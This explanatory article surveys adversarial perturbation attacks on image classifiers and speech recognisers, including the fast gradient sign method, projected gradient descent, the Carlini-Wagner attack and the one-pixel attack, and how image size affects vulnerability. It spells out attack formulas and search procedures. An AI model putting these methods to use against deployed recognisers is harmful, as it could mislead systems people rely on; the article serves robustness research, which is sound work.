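# Extending adversarial perturbation attacks from small images to ImageNet and speech recognition

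## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what changes with larger images and with sound?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that makes a recogniser give a wrong answer, although people still see or hear the original. A recogniser here is any trained model that turns a picture into a label or a recording into text. If x is the original input and δ (delta) is the change, the attacker gives the recogniser x + δ. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the field's standard example, in which a network labels a photograph "Panda" but gives a different label to a copy that people can't distinguish from the original.

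The idea predates modern neural networks. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown by 2004 that they could get past the simple linear classifiers in spam filters this way. Current work starts with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who coined the term "adversarial examples" for inputs of the form x + δ in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found them for every network they studied. Their results also show that the direction of a change matters far more than its size. On MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (pixels run from 0 to 1) left the digits hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Computed perturbations roughly a sixteenth that size brought accuracy to zero.

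Attackers developed many of the early methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two sets of tiny pictures with ten possible labels each. Conditions differ for larger photographs with a thousand possible labels, and for speech, which could contain any sentence. Models are still vulnerable to such attacks, and NIST lists resisting them without losing accuracy as an open problem.

### Goals, access and success

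An untargeted attack succeeds if the recogniser gives any wrong output. If C(x) is the label the recogniser assigns and y is the correct one, the attacker wants C(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack must produce an output t that the attacker chose in advance, so that C(x + δ) = t. The targeted attack is harder, because any targeted success on a wrong label is also an untargeted success.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A gradient lists, for each input value, how fast some quantity, such as the model's error, would rise if that value rose slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs, and each request for an output is called a query. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) distinguish queries that return a score for every label from the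 harder case of queries that return only the winning label. An attacker can also compute δ on a different model, called the surrogate, and if δ fools the real model too, the perturbation transfers. A universal perturbation is one fixed δ that works on many different inputs. White-box access is a generous assumption, which researchers make mainly to learn how a system fares against the worst possible opponent.

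An attack's outcome can be reported as a success rate or as robust accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model labels 780 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an untargeted attack makes it mislabel 390 of those and leaves the other 390 correct. Dong and colleagues count untargeted successes only among images that the model labeled correctly before the attack, so the success rate is 390/780, or 50%. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model labels correctly both before and under attack, which is 390/1,000, or 39%. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues calculate the success rate over all the test images, so readers need to know which inputs a success rate counts before they can interpret it.

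### How large is a perturbation?

Take a grey picture of three pixels with brightness 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and let δ = (0.03, 0, −0.04). The recogniser receives (0.23, 0.50, 0.86). Researchers commonly measure such a change in one of three ways:

- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed: here 2.
- ℓ2 is the Euclidean length of the change: √(0.03² + 0² + 0.04²) = 0.05.
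- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value: here 0.04.

These measures rank perturbations differently. The perturbation (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) has the same ℓ∞ size as the first one, but it changes every pixel and has a larger ℓ2 size, about 0.069. The perturbation (0, 0, −0.50) has an ℓ0 size of only 1, but its ℓ2 size is ten times that of the first, and anyone would notice it.

The budget is the largest perturbation that an attack may use. It is written ε (epsilon) for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and k for a number of pixels, down to k = 1 in the one-pixel attack. Conventions vary, which makes papers harder to compare. Some papers let pixel values run from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so ε = 8 on the first scale is the same budget as ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.031 on the second. A colour pixel holds three values. An earlier attack counted a change to each colour separately, but Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards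 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count the pixel as one change if any of the three values differs. They also concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, so a small δ makes it likely but not certain that people still see x.

### Three gradient attacks

An attacker can look for the most damaging δ within a fixed budget, as the first two methods below do, or for the smallest δ that reaches a fixed goal, as the third does.

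All three rely on a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a given label. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, J(x, y), which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to label y for input x. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

#### The fast gradient sign method

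Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a method that takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here ∇ₓJ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1, −1, or 0 if the entry is zero. The formula comes from approximating the loss as linear near x: J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ · ∇ₓJ. If no value may move by more than ε, the last term is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the three-pixel picture, suppose the gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) and ε is 0.04. Then δ = (0.04, −0.04, 0.04), and the loss should rise by about 0.04 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.14. The third pixel has a quarter of the first one's influence but moves just as far, because under an ℓ∞ limit, moving it less would not allow the other pixels to move more.

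Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, with a perturbation the size of the smallest increment in an ordinary 8-bit image. But their single-step method is crude, and allowing larger perturbations helps little. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that it produced ImageNet error rates between 63% and 69% for perturbation limits from 2 to 32. This is probably because the method relies on a linear approximation that holds only close to x, and a large step goes beyond that range.

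#### Iterated and projected gradient descent

The obvious repair is to take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, start from x₀ = x and repeat

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)))

where α is the step size. Clipping moves any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit, and also keeps it within the legal range for a pixel. If the first pixel starts at 0.20 with ε = 0.04 and α = 0.015, three upward steps would take it to 0.245, and clipping returns it to 0.24. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale, and for ε = 16 they took 20 of them. For a targeted attack one replaces y by the target t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for t.

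*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats these methods as attempts to maximise J(x + δ, y) over all δ within the budget. The fast gradient sign method attempts this in one step. The paper's own version, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within the budget, takes gradient steps, and after each step projects the result onto the nearest allowed point. For an ℓ∞ budget, this projection is the clipping described above. For an ℓ2 budget, it shortens δ to length ε whenever δ is longer than ε.

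Random starts reduce the risk that the search stalls at a weak perturbation. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better than PGD. The clustering is decent evidence for small images, though it can't rule out a rare δ that gradients don't lead to and that raises the loss much more. PGD was still the standard benchmark attack in 2025, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

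#### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had originally asked for the smallest δ that produces a chosen label. A hard condition of that kind is awkward for gradient methods, so they replaced it with a penalty for missing the goal. Carlini and Wagner kept this plan and found a much better penalty. Their ℓ2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

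The Zᵢ are the logits, the raw scores that the network gives each label before it converts them to probabilities. With κ = 0, f is how far the highest-scoring other label leads the target. If "cat" scores 5.0, "dog" 3.2 and "ship" 1.0, and the target is "dog", then f = 1.8. Once "dog" scores as high as "cat", f is zero and only the size of δ is left to reduce. If κ is positive, the target must beat every other label by a margin.

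Cross-entropy, the more obvious penalty, did worst of the seven they compared on MNIST, with about three times the distortion of the best. They attribute this to the gradient of such a penalty, which is tiny near the original image and grows very fast near the target, so no single value of c suits the whole search. Even with the better penalty, the attack fails if c is too small, and if c is too large, the search moves too quickly toward the target and adds unnecessary distortion. In their comparison, they tried 20 values of c by binary search and ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each, whereas the fast method takes a single step.

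To find very small perturbations, the attack writes each pixel of x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the pixels don't need clipping. Image files store pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and rounding to these values can undo a very small δ. Carlini and Wagner therefore round the image, repair it pixel by pixel if necessary, and only then count a success.

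The other two measures, ℓ∞ and ℓ0, need workarounds. A direct ℓ∞ penalty acts only on the single largest change, so the search swings back and forth between two pixels. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each round. The ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack, freezes the pixel that contributed least, and repeats until the ℓ2 attack fails.

### What goes in and what comes out

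CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet is a far larger collection of labelled photographs and the basis of an annual competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes. Attack papers mostly use the 2012 competition's version, which has over a million training images and, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), 50,000 validation images. The speech figures below follow *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which treats a recording as a waveform, a list of amplitude values (audio samples) at 16,000 a second.

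| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Ten seconds of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours | 224 × 224 pixels × 3 colours | 10 s × 16,000 audio samples |
| Number of values | 3,072 | 150,528 | 160,000 |
| Range of each value | 0 to 255 | 0 to 255 | −32,768 to 32,767 |
| Possible outputs | 10 labels | 1,000 labels | as many as there are sentences |

ImageNet input sizes vary with the network. Inception v3, a frequent target of attacks, takes 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. An ImageNet picture and ten seconds of speech contain roughly similar numbers of values, both dozens of times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but the networks that process them produce different kinds of output.

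An image classifier usually takes raw pixels and returns one score per label. A speech recogniser has more stages, which Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) describe in *SoK*. Preprocessing finds the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies. The system then cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 20 milliseconds long, and computes spectral features that describe how much energy each frame holds at different frequencies, on a scale that imitates human hearing. A neural network turns these features into probabilities for each character in each frame. In many of the systems that researchers attacked first, this network was recurrent, meaning that it carried information forward from frame to frame. Finally, a decoder searches for a likely text. It might merge the frame-by-frame string "ll-oo-ck", where the dash stands for "no character", into "lock".

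The feature stage has no counterpart in most image models. Engineers wrote its formulas by hand, and it discards information. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that quite different waveforms can therefore produce nearly the same features. An attacker can exploit this by making a sound that people can't understand but whose features match those of a spoken command. A gradient attack on the waveform has to backpropagate through the feature stage as well as the network.

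### What can change when an attack moves

The same ℓ∞ budget allows a larger ℓ2 perturbation when the input has more values. With a budget of ε, a perturbation of n values can reach an ℓ2 size of ε√n. For ε = 8/255, that is about 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and about 12.2 on ImageNet, which is about seven times as large. More values also mean more candidates to check for any method that searches for the right pixels one at a time.

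A speech recogniser outputs a sentence instead of a single label, which changes both the targets an attacker can choose and the difficulty of reaching them. An image classifier gives each label a score that the attack can raise directly, but a sentence has no score of its own. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, chooses among 28 symbols in each of 50 frames a second, so ten seconds of sound allow 28⁵⁰⁰ symbol sequences, and many different sequences decode to the same text. The attacker therefore needs a loss that covers a whole sentence, such as connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which sums the probabilities of all the ways to align the sentence with the frames. Untargeted attacks are also much less useful on speech because, as Carlini and Wagner remark, a transcript that reads "sentense" for "sentence" does little for an attacker.

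Whether δ reaches the model intact depends on how the input is delivered. A file fed directly into a recogniser keeps every value the attacker computed. Kurakin and colleagues printed perturbed ImageNet pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs; many, but not all, of the perturbations survived. Sound played aloud is altered more. After leaving the loudspeaker, it weakens with distance, reflects off walls, mixes with background noise and passes through a microphone and its filters before it reaches the recogniser. Carlini and Wagner avoided these changes in their 2018 attack by feeding the recogniser the file itself.

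## Are larger images easier or harder to attack?

Larger images are usually easier to attack when the attacker is limited in how much each pixel value can change. This advantage mostly disappears, and sometimes reverses, if the limit is on the total length of the perturbation instead. Researchers disagree about why size matters, and in particular about whether the cause is the images or the networks. The oldest explanation uses only a linear model.

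### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a classifier gives the input x a score w·x, meaning that it multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. A perturbation changes the score by w·δ. As in the fast gradient sign method, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does best by moving every value by the full ε, here in the direction that its weight favours. The score then changes by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

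where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that ε stays the same as images grow, while the sum keeps getting larger. Take m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. The score moves by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 picture and by 5.9 for an ImageNet picture, and nobody could see either change. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, the computed perturbation typically moves the score √n times as far as random noise does, which is about 55 times on CIFAR-10 and 388 times on ImageNet.

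This example assumes that the average weight stays at 0.01 for images of any size, which Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Engineers normally start training with random weights of typical size 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. The sizes of n such weights add up to about √n. An ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture, so the same ε moves the score about 7 times as far, not 49 times.

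In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of w. For small perturbations, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by about ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that before training, this norm grows as √n, almost regardless of the architecture. Their theorems cover fully connected and convolutional networks with the usual random weights, but not residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

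Training changes the weights, so the result might not hold for trained networks and has to be tested on them. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unperturbed images was the same at every size, but the gradient norm grew in proportion to √n and the networks became more vulnerable to PGD as the images got larger.

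Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has perturbed, weakened the effect of image size on vulnerability. This effect disappeared when the training perturbations were strong enough, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

### What the same budget allows at different sizes

Since an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows an ℓ2 length of up to ε√n, the same ε permits a longer perturbation on a larger image. The conversion also works in the other direction, by spreading an ℓ2 budget evenly over all the values:

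| Budget | CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | ImageNet (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 | ℓ2 length up to 0.87 | ℓ2 length up to 6.1 |
| ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | ℓ2 length up to 1.74 | ℓ2 length up to 12.2 |
| ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | 2.3/255 per value | 0.33/255 per value |
| ℓ2 budget of 10 | 46/255 per value | 6.6/255 per value |

An ℓ2 budget therefore means little without the image size. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates attacks on a large network with an ℓ2 budget of 10, which would allow gross distortion of a CIFAR-10 image. A budget of 0.5 is common for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it comes to a third of a step per value on the 0–255 scale. To keep visibility roughly constant, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set the ℓ2 budget by multiplying the per-value limit by √n. This also preserves the ratio between the ℓ2 lengths of the image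 and the perturbation.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows the same maximum brightness change per pixel on every dataset, but the ℓ2 length it allows grows with the number of pixels. Even at 4/255, the budget many ImageNet papers use instead, a perturbation can have 3.5 times the ℓ2 length that 8/255 allows on CIFAR-10.

The √n in the theorems comes from this conversion. At initialisation, the ℓ2 length of the gradient of each output score does not depend on the image size, so a fixed ℓ2 budget should move the scores about equally far in small and large images. A larger image helps the attacker only because the same limit per value allows a perturbation with a larger ℓ2 length.

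In 2016, Carlini and Wagner found that their attack could succeed with smaller changes per value on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images that it had classified correctly, with target labels drawn from 100 random classes, and reached the target every time. The average ℓ2 length of the perturbation was 0.96, against 0.33 on CIFAR-10. But Inception v3's inputs have 87 times as many values, so the typical change per value fell from 1.5 grey levels to about 0.5. The ℓ∞ version of the attack needed a largest change of 0.006 on average, less than half the 0.013 it needed on CIFAR-10.

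Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could give an image any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, which changes the pixel by one grey level. The average changes they reported were slightly larger. One average was 0.006, or about 1.5 grey levels, and the average for the least likely label was about 2.6 grey levels.

The result stood out because older targeted attacks had done worse as the task got harder. The fast gradient sign method reached an average target for 51% of the CIFAR-10 images but only 2% of the ImageNet ones, and an earlier sparse attack was too slow to run on ImageNet. The iterated gradient method still reached 99% on ImageNet. Much of ImageNet's apparent difficulty therefore came from weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner also warned that results for different models are not directly comparable, and their two networks differed in much more than image size.

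### When the attacker can change only part of the image

A cleaner way to study dimension is to keep the network and the images fixed and vary how many values the attacker may touch. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, did this and found that the success of PGD depends almost entirely on one quantity:

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

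Here dim X is the number of values in the whole input, and V is the subspace in which the perturbation must stay. In the ImageNet experiments, V was a random selection of colour values, so dim V is the number of values the attacker may change. The exponent p specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. For ℓ∞, 1/p is zero and q is 1, while for ℓ2, p and q are both 2.

Suppose an attacker who can change all 150,528 values succeeds at some rate with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. If the attacker can change only a random quarter of the values, the same success rate takes four times the budget, 8/255. Under an ℓ2 budget, the factor is √(1/4) = 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the attacker only needs to double the budget.

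A linear model gives the same formula. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker can move the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights on the inputs they can change. A random quarter of the weights holds about a quarter of the full sum. Under an ℓ2 budget, the shift is instead proportional to the length of the vector of those weights. A random quarter of the weights has about a quarter of the total squared weight, so its length is about half that of the full vector.

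To test this on ImageNet, Godfrey and colleagues attacked a ResNet50 on 10,000 validation images, using 16 steps of PGD and a new random V for each image. They tried eight budgets and eight sizes of V. The success curves for different V were far apart when plotted against ε alone, but nearly coincided when plotted against the formula. The same happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Success dropped sharply only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of the values.

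The reported success rates include images that the network misclassified without any attack. Its accuracy was about 73%, so about 27% of images counted as successes from the start. The formula also holds less well for p = 1, where the budget limits the sum of all the changes. It describes randomly chosen values, so an attacker who picks pixels carefully, as sparse attacks do, can expect to do better.

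The close fit supports the linear explanation, but it doesn't directly answer the question about larger images. Godfrey and colleagues varied how much of the same picture the attacker could change, and they kept the network the same. A new network trained on larger pictures also starts with smaller weights. That is why the effect of an ℓ∞ attack grows in proportion to the number of values in Godfrey and colleagues' formula, while Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that it grows with the square root of that number.

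### Enlarged digits and resized photographs

Shafahi and colleagues argue that size alone does not make images fundamentally easier to attack. They enlarge each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. They prove that if every possible classifier for the small digits is vulnerable to attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε, every classifier for the enlarged digits is equally vulnerable with a budget of b·ε, and vice versa. The two budgets allow the same change per pixel.

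Enlarging a picture helps neither the attacker nor the defender. An attacker can enlarge a perturbation along with the picture, which multiplies the perturbation's length by b. A defender can average each block back into one pixel, which shrinks any perturbation of length b·ε to ε or less.

Networks don't learn this defence with normal training, and those trained on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the one trained on the originals. With adversarial training, the results followed the theorem closely, and each doubling of the width doubled the ℓ2 budget an attacker needed. This agrees well with the experiment by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures, where adversarial training also removed the effect of size. In both experiments the extra pixels carried no information, and the added vulnerability came from how the networks had learned to use them.

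Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, found a less regular pattern. They resized the images of five datasets, trained a network for each size and ran four attacks with ℓ∞ budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the smallest images were the most robust in nearly every test without a defence. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred labels, the original 32 × 32 images were more robust than both the halved and the doubled versions. They suggest that halving removes detail the classifier needs, while doubling gives the attacker more pixels to change.

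On ImageNet, the attacks cut the accuracy of undefended networks to between 0 and 3.1% at every image size. The perturbation budgets were too large to reveal a difference between sizes, so Pan and Zufelt drew no conclusion about size. When they compressed or smoothed the images before classification, larger images did better against small perturbations, probably because more useful detail survived. That advantage may not last against an attacker who plans for the defence, since Shafahi and colleagues note that other researchers had broken defences of this kind by 2018.

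Pan and Zufelt also varied contrast, and higher contrast usually made networks more robust. On MNIST, networks trained on half-contrast digits fell as much as 33 percentage points behind the others under the fast gradient sign method at 16/255. Their explanation is that sharper edges are easier to recognise. The budget probably matters too, because halving the contrast halves the differences between pixels, which makes the same ε twice as large relative to the features the network must detect.

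*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on real photographs. The researchers shrank high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. The pictures were of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and dishes of food (Food-30), or were made by ten image generators (ResynthDB), where the task was to name the generator. The networks covered four architectures, each trained normally and with each of three defences.

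For each network, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled it on each image, which avoids the problem that Pan and Zufelt had on ImageNet. They then recorded the mean squared change per value that sufficed for 90% of the correctly classified images. For the most robust network at each size, this threshold fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30 and more than 20 on ResynthDB between 64 and 400 pixels. Converted into the units used above, the thresholds look like this:

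| Most robust network | Typical change per value, 64 → 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 → 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 → 1.7 grey levels | 2.9 → 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 → 1.9 grey levels | 2.0 → 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 → 0.4 grey levels | 0.9 → 1.2 |

The larger photographs needed smaller changes per value but longer perturbations overall. The √n rule predicts a 6.25-fold fall in the change per value, but the actual fall was between about 2.4-fold and 4.8-fold. Some undefended networks were much more vulnerable than the rule predicts. On ResynthDB, the typical change that fooled a plain ResNet50 fell more than elevenfold, so the larger images there were easier to attack by either measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size may matter more when a classifier relies on weak cues, as it presumably must to tell one image generator from another.

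Targeted attacks became easier too. On Food-30, a targeted attack needed 3.6 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64 pixels, and 2.6 times at 400 pixels. On ResynthDB, this ratio did not fall steadily and was slightly higher at 400 pixels than at 64.

### Image size or image complexity?

MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, almost the same as the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 picture, and both datasets have ten labels. Yet Shafahi and colleagues found the CIFAR-10 networks much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The number of values can't explain that difference. They attribute it mainly to the greater complexity of CIFAR-10, whose photographs of frogs and trucks vary in many more ways than digits do.

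Their theory makes this idea more precise. Imagine every possible image as a point in a cube with one dimension per value. In high dimensions, nearly every point in the cube lies close to any region that fills half of it. If a class of images is spread widely enough, most of its members must therefore lie near the region of some other label, whatever classifier one builds. In the form that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give, a random image from the class is either misclassified already or open to an attack of ℓ2 length ε with a probability of at least

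1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. For pure noise, spread evenly over the cube, U is 1, and a length of 1 is enough to make at least 99% of the images vulnerable. On ImageNet that is less than one grey level per value.

In real images, unlike in noise, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a class occupies a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volumes of their classes and found that these shrink at least exponentially as the number of values grows. With such a large U, the guaranteed probability falls below zero, and the theorem no longer rules out a robust classifier. The estimates are rough because they relied on tens of thousands of altered copies of a few hundred or a few thousand originals per class. Still, they make it hard to attribute the vulnerability of large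 photographs to the geometry of the cube alone.

Shrinking a photograph doesn't answer the question either, because it removes detail along with pixels. The same study also tested networks built on CLIP, a pretrained image model. These networks resize every picture to 224 × 224 before classifying it, yet the mean squared change that fooled the undefended version on Food-30 fell more than sixfold as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels. The size of the network's input can't explain this drop, so the remaining explanations are the extra detail and the number of values the attacker controls.

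Adversarial training removed the effect of image size when researchers enlarged pictures by copying pixels, but not when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used real photographs. Real detail may give attackers options that copied pixels don't, although the training methods also differed. Detail also helps the defender. On a 12-class version of ImageNet, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness with full-size photographs than with shrunken ones. Reducing the resolution is therefore a poor substitute for training a more robust network.

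Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, from the data and from the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers some evidence that the networks contribute. It estimates the number of independent directions in which an image can vary while a network still assigns it to the same class. More robust networks had fewer such directions, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks had about 250 by one estimate, while natural images had about 10. This is only a correlation across networks, but it suggests that they accept much variation that real images never show and that an attacker can use.

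## Why does changing one pixel work less often on ImageNet?

A larger image helps an attacker who may change every value slightly, but not one who may change only a fixed number of pixels, because each pixel is a smaller part of the picture. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) tested an attack that changes a single pixel. It fooled three networks on 63.5% to 72.9% of a set of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, but it fooled an ImageNet network on only 16% of pictures. Image size probably accounts for part of that gap, and much of the rest comes from differences between the experiments.

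### How the attack finds its pixel

The attacker sees only the probability that the network gives to each label. A candidate attack is a list of five numbers: the column and row of a pixel, and the red, green and blue values of its new colour. The search starts from 400 candidates with random positions and colours, and improves them by differential evolution, a general-purpose method that combines existing candidates into new ones. To make a new candidate, it picks three old ones at random, a, b and c, and computes

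child = a + 0.5 · (b − c)

This is the standard form; the paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets, which is probably a misprint. Suppose a is (10, 12, 200, 40, 90), b is (20, 8, 250, 100, 30) and c is (14, 16, 150, 60, 70). Half the difference between b and c is (3, −4, 50, 20, −20), so the child is (13, 8, 250, 60, 70), a reddish pixel a few places away from a. These steps are large while the candidates are scattered and shrink once most of them have gathered around a promising pixel, which makes the search finer.

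Each generation produces 400 children. Each child competes only with the parent at the same position in the list, and the better of the two survives. This keeps the population varied, since a single good candidate can't displace all the others at once. The search ends after at most 100 generations, or about 40,000 trials.

A candidate is better if it gives the target label a higher probability in a targeted attack, or the correct label a lower probability in the untargeted attack on ImageNet. The search stops early if the target label's probability exceeds 50% on CIFAR-10, or if the correct label's probability falls below 5% on ImageNet.

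The attack can change the chosen pixel's colour by any amount, and the change is usually large. In the successful attacks, each of the pixel's colour values changed by 123 to 158 levels out of 255 on average, depending on the network. The perturbation is therefore small only in its ℓ0 size. On ImageNet, a change of 158 levels in each colour has an ℓ2 length of about 1.07, slightly more than the average of 0.96 that Carlini and Wagner needed to reach every target on Inception v3. A perturbation of that length seems less effective when it is all in one pixel.

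### Three experiments that differ in more than image size

The highest success rates come from a version of CIFAR-10 on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. That version's 300,000 test images include rotated, clipped and blurred copies, and some have stray bad pixels. Su and colleagues later repeated the attack on the original CIFAR-10 test set, with slightly modified networks.

| | Altered CIFAR-10 (Kaggle) | Original CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
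|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | three | three | AlexNet |
| Pictures attacked | 500 per network | 500 per network, all correctly labelled at first | 150 |
| Runs per picture | nine targeted | one untargeted | one untargeted |
| Most trials per picture | 360,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Untargeted success | 63.5% to 72.9% | 22.6% to 35.2% | 16.04% |

For the altered pictures, Su and colleagues ran one targeted attack for each of the nine wrong labels instead of an untargeted attack, and counted a picture as fooled if any of the nine succeeded. A single targeted attack succeeded only 17% to 23% of the time.

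The original CIFAR-10 results suggest that these nine chances don't explain the high figures. Su and colleagues also combined nine targeted runs there, each with a smaller search of 300 candidates and 50 generations, and did no better than with one larger untargeted run. The combined success rates for the three networks were 22.7%, 32.0% and 30.3%, against 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% for the untargeted run.

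The choice of pictures seems to matter more than their size. Switching from altered to original CIFAR-10 pictures cut the success rate by about half or more, though the image size stayed the same. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were more accurate and more confident on the cleaner pictures. They also attacked pictures the networks had already misclassified in the altered set, but excluded such pictures from the original set.

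The original CIFAR-10 figures are therefore a better comparison for ImageNet, and they leave a much smaller gap. That gap is also uncertain, because the ImageNet success rate of 16% comes from only 150 pictures. This means about 24 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 23%. The weakest CIFAR-10 result, 22.6%, is just inside that interval.

AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, also complicates the comparison because Su and colleagues measured its accuracy at only 57%. The attack's 16% success rate can't include the pictures AlexNet got wrong from the start, because those alone would come to over 40%. But a network with such low accuracy probably has low confidence in many of its correct answers, which should make them easier to change. If so, the attack might have worked even less often on a more accurate ImageNet network.

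### How thinly the search is spread

Su and colleagues were short of time, so they used the same search settings for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. Those settings allow 40,000 trials, or about 39 for each of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. AlexNet's 227 × 227 input has 51,529 pixels, so the search can't try even one colour at each.

Each pixel can take 16.8 million colours, so neither search tries more than a tiny fraction of the possible changes. But suppose the most damaging colours are usually extreme ones, with red, green and blue each at 0 or 255. Each position then has only eight colours to try. A CIFAR-10 picture has 8,192 such combinations of position and colour, which 40,000 trials could cover almost five times. An ImageNet picture has 412,232, and the same number of trials could cover less than a tenth of them.

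Differential evolution concentrates on regions that look promising, so it doesn't need to try every possible change. It works best when neighbouring pixels have similar effects. Still, the ImageNet attacks took more trials, an average of 25,600 compared with 12,400 to 20,000 on altered CIFAR-10, and Su and colleagues expected a larger search to succeed more often. For some of the ImageNet images on which the attack failed, there may well be a one-pixel change that would have fooled AlexNet but that the search didn't find.

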